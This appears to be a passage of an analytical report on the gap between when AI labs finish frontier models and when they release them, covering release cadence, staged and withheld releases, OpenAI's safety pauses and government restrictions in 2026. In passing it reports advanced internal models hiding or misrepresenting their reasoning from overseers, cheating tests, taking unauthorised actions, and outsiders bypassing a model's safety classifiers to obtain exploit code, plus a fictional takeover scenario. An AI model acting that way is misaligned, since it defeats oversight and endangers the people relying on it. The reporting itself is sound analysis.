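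OpenAI released GPT-4o more than two months after the first checkpoint known to have gone to outside testers, and GPT-5.5 three weeks after, but that difference may reflect only when OpenAI invited testers. o3 came out 117 days after its first results were published and Astra 34 days after, but a lab can choose when to publish results. There is no early case to compare with Mythos Preview, because OpenAI did not disclose when its staff began using GPT-4.

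The early cases are probably not typical either. GPT-4 and o1 are on the list because people remember that OpenAI had them long before releasing them. If a lab had released a model three weeks after finishing it in 2023, few people would have remarked on it, and its dates would be harder to find today.

Recent cases have the opposite problem, in that their lags look shorter than they are. A table made in early December 2026 can include a model finished that September only if its lag was under three months. If a lab is still holding a model from that month, the table leaves it out, and outsiders may not even know that it exists. Such gaps should be rarer for 2022 and 2023, because labs have since released most of what they were going to release from those years.

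The longer waits of 2026 are also evidence against a steady decline. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public could buy a model of the same class. Internal use starts after pretraining, so the wait from the end of pretraining was longer and could have approached GPT-4's. OpenAI held Astra back for part of the summer, and Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. All three were flagship models. Most of the short lags were for releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which improved on a model released two or three months earlier.

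The lag most likely fell between GPT-4 and 2025, perhaps by half, and then stopped falling or rose again for the most capable models. A few more dates could overturn this. If OpenAI disclosed when it finished pretraining GPT-5 and Astra, there would be comparable lags for three of its models instead of only GPT-4.

### How often labs release models

The evidence that release intervals have shortened is much stronger, because release dates are public. Two counts of releases cover the period since 2023. The last column of the table shows the average interval between one lab's flagship releases, calculated by dividing the flagship count among the seven labs it covers.

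| Year | All tracked releases, ten labs | Flagship releases, seven labs | Average interval per lab, from the flagship count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 8 (from March) | 8.4 months |
| 2024 | 55 | 12 | 7.0 months |
| 2025 | 84 | 24 | 3.5 months |
| 2026 | 55 (to 31 July) | 23 (first half) | 1.8 months |

The larger count comes from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated analysis. Its yearly totals all come from one source, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, which lists 223 releases since June 2018. OpenAI released 63 of them and the French lab Mistral 32. Keenable does not verify such pages, so any omissions or errors in the tracker carry over. The list must also include many small and intermediate models, since it has 84 releases from ten labs in one year.

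Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It has fewer entries and a narrower definition than Keenable's count but shows the same trend. Its 2023 figure covers less than ten months, so the eight releases equal about ten in a full year. On that basis, releases rose about 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025, while Keenable's total rose fourfold. The per-lab averages are rough, especially for 2023, when some of the seven labs had barely started.

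The labs did not all speed up together. *Plotting AI model release cadence* found that OpenAI and Anthropic were accelerating, that Google's pace was nearly flat until the second quarter of 2026, and that DeepSeek kept to about one release a quarter. It counted no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, could count as one. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 155.1, nearly level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.3.

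Epoch AI's dates confirm the fast pace at the two leading labs. OpenAI released five successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026 (GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5), an average of 52 days apart. Anthropic released its Opus models, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, an average of 82 days apart.

Part of the increase comes from dividing progress into smaller steps. The five OpenAI releases raised the ECI score from 150.0 to 158.2, an average of 1.6 points each, and GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5. Counting only models that took the lead on a benchmark index avoids this problem. On the index Keenable used, the average gap between new leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

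Google's 2026 releases show that the interval between releases can reveal little about the lag. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) covers a period in which Google released a version of Flash, its smaller, cheaper model, about every five weeks. But it released no flagship model for 236 days, between Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and Argon on 13 October. During those months it built one flagship that it cancelled and pretrained another. Someone who looked only at the Flash releases would have concluded that Google was releasing its work quickly.

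### Why releases can speed up while the lag stays the same

Suppose a lab finishes a new model every c months and releases each one L months later. Model n is finished at month n × c and released at month n × c + L. The next model is released at month (n + 1) × c + L. The interval between the two releases is c, whatever the value of L, because a constant lag delays every release by the same amount.

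The lag does determine how many models the lab holds. At any moment, the unreleased models are those it finished during the past L months. It finishes one every c months, so there are on average:

unreleased models = L / c

Each unreleased model puts the lab's newest finished model another c months ahead of its newest public one, so the average age gap is (L / c) × c = L months.

Suppose a lab finishes a model every six months and releases each one four months later. For the first four months after it finishes a model, the gap between that model and the newest public one is six months. For the remaining two months, the lab's newest model is public and the gap is zero. The gap therefore averages four months.

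If the same lab finishes a model every two months and keeps the four-month lag, it always holds two unreleased models, because it finishes a new one whenever it releases an old one. The gap stays constant at four months. Customers get three times as many releases, but the average age of the models they don't yet have is unchanged.

Faster releases can reduce the share of time that the public has a lab's latest finished model. When the lag L is shorter than the interval c between releases, that share is 1 − L/c. When L is equal to c or longer, the share is zero. Assuming a three-month lag, the public would have had the newest finished model 64% of the time at the 2023 average interval of 8.4 months, but never at the early 2026 interval of 1.8 months. Any constant lag longer than 1.8 months also gives zero at the newer pace.

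If a lab finishes two models c months apart and their lags are L₁ and L₂ months, it releases them c + L₂ − L₁ months apart. For example, a lab that finishes a model every six months and cuts its lag from seven months to five will release the second model four months after the first. Two more such cuts bring the lag to one month, after which the interval has to return to about six months. Shorter lags can therefore explain a brief burst of releases, but not a three-year fall in the average interval. Most of that fall must come from labs finishing models more often.

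The calculation assumes that labs release every model they finish, in order. If a lab finishes a model every two months but releases only every second one, the public sees a release every four months, and the lab has more unreleased models than the formula gives. Even if a lab releases every model, the lag cannot be calculated from the interval alone. OpenAI's average of 52 days between releases is equally consistent with a lag of 28 days, which would mean about half an unreleased model on average, and a lag of 117 days, which would mean more than two.

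## Holding models back for safety and releasing them in stages

Some of the longest recent waits were deliberate. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models they considered too dangerous to give to everyone at once. They usually widened access in stages, from their own staff to selected outsiders and then to the public, with some abilities blocked. Of these cases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates.

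### Claude Mythos, from first internal use to Fable 5

Early signs during training suggested to Anthropic that the model would be very capable. Before letting most staff use it, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaved as intended, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. Anthropic then made a first early version available to staff on 24 February 2026. The review would have added at most about a day to the schedule.

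In late March, a misconfigured content system exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft blog posts in which the company said it had finished training Mythos and planned an unusually slow release. A small group of customers would first try the model on cybersecurity work, and API access would then expand gradually. Anthropic also wanted to wait because the model was very expensive to run, and it wanted to make Mythos much more efficient "before any general release". Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was already testing a new model with selected customers.

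On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and opened it to partners only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic restricted access mainly because Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them without human help.

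Anthropic stated in the system card that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It had concluded that those risks remained low. Anthropic therefore restricted the model voluntarily, based on its judgement about hacking, and a lab with the same written policy could have put the model on sale.

It is also unclear how much the decision delayed the model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. That seems to conflict with the leaked drafts, in which Anthropic expected to widen access through the API. Either way, there was no planned public release date to measure a delay from.

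In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, to be initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI had held GPT-2 back as a general precaution, without knowing what effect convincing machine-written text would have, and thezvi thinks the model proved harmless. Anthropic had much more specific evidence, because Mythos had already found flaws.

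Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June, together with Mythos 5 for partners. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic head of product, attributed the timing largely to greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mentions the suspension alongside a similar request to OpenAI.

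| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, to an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| By 27 March | Selected customers, for testing | At most 31 |
| 7 April | About 50 partners, as Anthropic announced the model | 42 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations became eligible | 98 |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; partners, to Mythos 5 | 105 |

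Limited access was announced 42 days after first internal deployment, and a model in the same class became generally available after 105 days. Some outsiders waited less than 42 days. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, and the leak shows that outside testing had begun by 27 March.

The 105 days begin with Mythos Preview and end with the release of a successor, Fable 5. Anthropic expected partners who switched from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 to find the newer model comparable or somewhat stronger, so the figure measures how long the public waited for a level of ability rather than for a particular model. Mythos Preview never became generally available, so it has no public release lag of its own. Anthropic has not published the date when its staff first used Fable 5, but that model's lag was probably shorter than 105 days, because a successor would normally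 reach staff later than the model it replaces.

Safety work may not account for the whole wait. In the 63 days between the announcement and Fable 5, Anthropic improved its safeguards, but it also produced a model that it could sell for 40% of Mythos Preview's price. Whichever it finished first, it might still have waited for the other. Penn's explanation suggests that the safeguards took longer, but Anthropic has published no dates for either.

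### How the public gets part of a capability

Fable 5 is a partial release, because its classifiers pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts by competitors to distill the model. Users receive a notice whenever Opus 4.8 answers. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

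That percentage is an average over all users, so it reveals little about any one subject. If a share q of requests in a subject goes to the weaker model, the success rate that users get is roughly:

success rate = (1 − q) × stronger model's rate + q × weaker model's rate

Suppose Fable 5 could complete 80% of a set of biology tasks, Opus 4.8 could complete 60%, and the classifiers diverted 90% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Users would see a success rate of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 60% = 62%, only two percentage points higher than with Opus 4.8 alone. On coding tasks that never trigger a classifier, they would get Fable 5's full ability. On 9 June, the capability gap between what Anthropic's staff and its customers could use therefore nearly closed in some subjects and hardly changed in others.

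The harder the classifiers are to evade, the less of a dangerous ability the public can reach. In Anthropic's tests, where nobody was trying to evade them, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. In a public challenge, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Anthropic still thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely, and for that purpose it began keeping all business customers' traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days.

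Approved users can get the blocked abilities separately. Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Existing Glasswing partners moved to one of those levels. Access to the unrestricted models was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations when Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

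One class of model can therefore have different release lags for different users. A web developer got access to a Mythos-class model 105 days after Anthropic first used one internally. A security engineer outside Glasswing who needed the blocked abilities may have waited as long as 224 days, until the programme expanded in October, and anyone Anthropic would not approve has no date for access.

OpenAI planned a similar division for GPT-6 Astra. Two days before the launch, it said it would release the model broadly but at first reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A benchmark score from one of those testers could not show what ordinary subscribers could do with Astra that week.

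### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also interrupted its own use and training of unreleased models several times in 2026. Its general reason was that some models had behaved in unwanted ways during internal use and testing.

| Timing in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Undisclosed; limited access resumed several weeks before 20 July |
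| July | Research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied; many Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August |
| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Week before 28 September | Training of its most advanced models | Less than two weeks, until 1 October |
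| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given at the time |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers the first of these pauses. The company's existing tests had missed the problems, which appeared only when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that can stop a session partway through. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. The sample was small and OpenAI chose it, but the episode shows why a lab might want a period of restricted internal use before wider access, even after a model has passed its tests.

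The August pauses affected training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes them to the incident at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any aspect of AI development over safety. That is accurate if "development" means training, since the earlier pause had stopped staff from using a model. Fortune also noted that the framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. In that respect OpenAI was following a written rule, whereas Anthropic had gone beyond its own rules when it restricted Mythos Preview.

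NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

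Pausing training and delaying a release have opposite effects on the capability gap. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about 14 × 2/52 = 0.5 points. If a lab delays a release by two weeks while its researchers keep working, the gap widens by about that much. If it stops training for two weeks but releases its finished models on schedule, its own progress slows and the gap shrinks by the same amount, until the pause delays later releases too.

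The new safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If the number of chips is fixed, and running the models is what limits the speed of training, work that had taken ten weeks would take twelve. That would slow both the development of new models and their release.

### Whether future models should stay inside the labs

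In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to go further and keep new frontier models for internal use only. Some think the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

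The main concern in the sources is whether developers can control their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this. According to the sources, some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

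In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the debate is taking place.

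The report is good evidence that a serious disagreement exists, but weaker evidence of how widespread it is. Its two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, are a small group, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Mills also gives no test scores for the unreleased models. Some of the concern is public, however. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

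One compromise under discussion is for labs to keep their strongest models internal and sell the models' capabilities through narrower products. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this as access through business, scientific and mathematical applications, and includes the researchers' warning that internal testing and use are risky too. A frontier model might then never become generally available, making its release lag endless, although outsiders could still buy some of its results. Outsiders would also learn even less from product launches about what the labs have.

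Labs may keep a model internal for reasons other than safety, including commercial ones. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff heavily used an unnamed "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and that it had no plans to release the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions never meant for customers.

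### Whether withholding reduces risk

The main argument for withholding a model is that it gives defenders time. Once a model that can find software flaws is on general sale, attackers can use it as easily as defenders. If defenders get it first, they can repair some of the flaws before attackers find them. The researchers Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya call this head start an "adaptation buffer". The software developer Simon Willison made a similar case on the day Mythos was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), and thezvi expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model.

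Glasswing provides some evidence that the time was useful. By 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But the benefit depends on how many of these flaws the partners repaired, and a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if it leaks.

The buffer also differs in length from the release lag. It starts when defenders gain access and ends when attackers gain a comparable ability from any source. The first weeks after 24 February therefore counted towards the buffer only to the extent that Anthropic's staff and a few early testers were already finding and reporting flaws. The buffer did not necessarily end on 9 June, because Fable 5's classifiers kept the hacking ability from ordinary users. A rival's model without such protections could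 have ended it at any time, so no single lab can decide how long the buffer lasts. Anthropic itself warned in April that these capabilities would spread before long.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on AI Futures Notes, argues against withholding models. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. Its main concern is the loss of control to an AI whose goals no human shares, or to one that serves a very small group of people. In its simplified account, a lab first uses a model internally to automate AI research. That model helps build a stronger successor, whose goals depend on those of the model that built it. By the time the lab considers releasing an AI that could take over, the post argues, it has already made the decisive mistake internally, so a safety test that applies only before public release comes too late.

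*AI 2027* illustrates this order of events. In the scenario, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence. Company and government leaders defer to the superintelligence by December, but it does not kill anyone until 2030, long after people have lost the chance to stop it. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that the first step is likely.

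The second part of the argument is that if the public only has models that are months behind, governments, researchers and voters will be slower to understand what is coming and to respond. Safety researchers outside the labs will also have weaker models to study and work with. AI Futures Notes guesses that giving access to selected partners, as in Glasswing, does little to solve these problems. A wide gap also concentrates power in the company that has the better model. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* similarly calls the choice of who gets access to frontier models a new form of power, but doubts that government control would clearly be better.

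AI Futures Notes therefore recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it even favors releasing them publicly before using them for that research. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The post describes Mythos as withheld for "4 months and counting". That is correct for Mythos Preview, but it overstates how long Anthropic chose to withhold the model's abilities, because the public had most of them through Fable 5 for a few days in June. Anthropic also published a detailed system card on the day it announced Mythos Preview, its first for a model not on general sale, so outsiders could read about what the model did even though they could not check it themselves.

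AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, probably reduces that risk in the short term. It describes the effect over roughly one to five years as unclear, because gradual public release also teaches society about the dangers and equips many more defenders than a partner programme can. In the longer term, it says, delay is probably harmful. It also discusses, as a serious option, never releasing a model at the frontier, so that defenders always have better tools. This would be expensive and require discipline, and if the lab eventually abandoned the strategy, the public would face a sudden jump in capability that it had not prepared for.

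AI Futures Notes also concedes that competitors can use a public model to speed up their own research or train on its outputs, which brings dangerous AI closer and reduces the leading lab's margin for caution. It calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it, and notes that a lab could block some uses of its model for frontier AI research. The post says its view could easily change.

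Much of the disagreement comes from focusing on different dangers. Restricting Mythos Preview could reduce hacking by outsiders, which worried Willison and thezvi, but it could do nothing about a misaligned model already in use inside Anthropic. In 2026, OpenAI found serious problems in models it had not yet released, which gives some support to the view in AI Futures Notes that trouble starts before release. The events of that year also show that a lab can sometimes catch such problems during restricted internal use, which is an argument for starting with that stage before heavy internal use or public release.

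The danger from using Mythos Preview internally was probably still small. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that Mythos Preview could not speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If that judgement was right, the argument about automated research did not yet apply, and the case for giving defenders a head start was stronger. That would change with a model that does most of a lab's research, because withholding it from the public would not limit its most consequential use.

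AI Futures Notes acknowledges that delaying public release might still help if it also leads a lab to slow its internal work. OpenAI did both in September, when it paused training and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while its staff continued to use it, the combination the post warns against.

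## Delays caused by government review and regional rules

Governments can delay a model that a lab is ready to release. Until 2026 this happened mainly in Europe, where data protection law delayed some products. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The first intervention delayed public access by 19 days and the second by up to 13 days.

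### The 30-day window in the executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development, but the order sets no deadline for the answer. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Under the order, none of this can be interpreted as requiring a licence.

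In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick describe the 30 days as a review before public release and warn businesses that it could delay their access to new capabilities. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the order places the review before the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. If those partners then have exclusive access for two weeks, the public gets the model 44 days after the government did.

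How much of this is extra delay depends on what the lab still has to do. Suppose the government has the model for G days, the partners then have it for P days, and the lab needs T more days for its own testing and fixes, counted from the day it gives the government access. If the lab's work runs in parallel, then:

added delay = G + P − T, or zero if T is larger

With G = 30 and P = 14, a lab that needs 50 more days loses no time, while a lab that needs 20 loses 24 days. T also includes the partner phase if the lab would have run one anyway.

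Outside testing of earlier models gives a rough idea of T. For the six models from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 with known dates, outside testers got their first checkpoint 7 to 28 days before release. If the labs had given the government access on that day, a full 30-day window would have added 2 to 23 days, not counting any partner phase. The labs could have avoided this delay by sharing an earlier checkpoint, if the government accepted one.

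Nobody outside the process can check whether the finished framework follows the order's outline. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reported in early August that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could directly affect the lag, because Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models before release. If the institute had to wait for the US government to finish, its tests would come after the 30 days instead of during them.

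### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched on 9 June, US officials, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This testing ran alongside Anthropic's preparations, and there is no sign that it delayed the launch.

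At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all customers.

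The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. This is fairly strong evidence that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. The government did not publish evidence for its view.

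Commerce did not publish its legal reasoning either. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

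The export regulations apply much more clearly to a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, than to remote use of the model. Customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff and not ordinary users. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

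On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

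All 19 days were added to Anthropic's own schedule, because the model was already on sale. Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier while customers kept using Fable 5. If the technique was as dangerous as Sacks believed, a careful lab might have withdrawn the model for a few days anyway, and the order would have caused only the rest of the delay.

The suspension lengthened the time people went without the capability, but it did not change Fable 5's release lag, which ended on 9 June. From Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview on 24 February until 1 July, the public had a Mythos-class model for about 3 days and lacked one for 124. The order accounts for 15% of the days without one. Subscribers also lost part of their planned two-week trial. They got three days in June and another seven in July, during which Fable 5 could use up to half of their weekly limits.

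Future Anthropic models may also face delays. The Atlantic Council reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls but did not define when it would do so.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before it launched. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model in advance. The 60-day period for designing the voluntary framework had not ended, so OpenAI had no finished procedure to follow.

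The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios reported that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part. On 7 July OpenAI announced a global expansion of the preview, 9to5Mac reported. General release in ChatGPT and Codex followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, although Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026) noted that it could take another 24 hours to reach everyone.

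Nearly all of those thirteen days were probably added delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 26 June that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on" for that day. OpenAI used the time for more testing by outside experts and to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, but a company about to launch openly must have considered its essential tests finished. However, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also gives OpenAI's own uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for the phased release, so thirteen days is an upper limit on the added delay.

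OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). Conner disputes this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that no lab could treat such a request as optional two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The timing supports him, since OpenAI's general release came one day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. OpenAI didn't try to refuse, so it is unknown whether it could have.

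| Measure in 2026 | Length | Effect on the public's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of Fable 5's safeguards, before 9 June | Undisclosed | None known; it ran alongside Anthropic's own tests |
| Export controls on Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | 19 days without access, after release |
| Export controls on Mythos 5, 12 June to at least 26 June | At least 14 days | None directly; only approved partners had access |
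| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | Up to 13 days added |
| Voluntary framework, due by 1 August | Up to 30 days, plus any partner phase | Zero if the lab's own work takes as long |

At the recent rate of progress, the 13-day delay for GPT-5.6 is equivalent to only about 0.5 ECI points. Converting days to points this way would understate the effect on Anthropic's customers, who lost the full improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 for 19 days.

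### Later releases in the EU and UK

Some models reach Europeans later than Americans, so a release lag has to be specified for a place as well as a form of access. The lag in a region is the US lag plus the regional delay. The best evidence on regional delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers identified those that came to the EU or UK later than to the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

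Of the 375 releases, companies delayed or withheld 11% (about 41) in the EU and 7% (about 26) in the UK. These add up to roughly GovAI's total of 68 cases, so the total seems to count models affected in both places twice, which would mean fewer than 68 models were affected. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. Users in Britain never had to wait for the model that led the ECI. Users in the EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic did not offer Claude 3 Opus through its web app there, though European developers could use it through the API from the day it launched in the US.

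GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and three are unexplained. Data protection law was the leading regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and it seemed to hinder image, audio and video features more than text. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the law's wording alone can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

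The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. This is only weak evidence that the Act won't do so in the future, because its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and so applied only during the last ten months of the data. Regulators could not enforce those duties until August 2026, after the data end.

The causes of the delays are the least certain part of the study. Companies seldom publish their full reasons for skipping a market, and blaming regulation is more convenient than admitting that a product isn't ready. GovAI also looked only for the primary cause, so the 56 cases do not show that the companies would have released on time without the rules. The figures measure only how much later Europe got models than the US, so they would miss any delay in which a lab held a model back everywhere until its European paperwork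 was complete.

Regional delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans. The export-control order fits that view because it targeted foreigners, although Americans lost access to Fable 5 for just as long.

### Which rules also reach internal use

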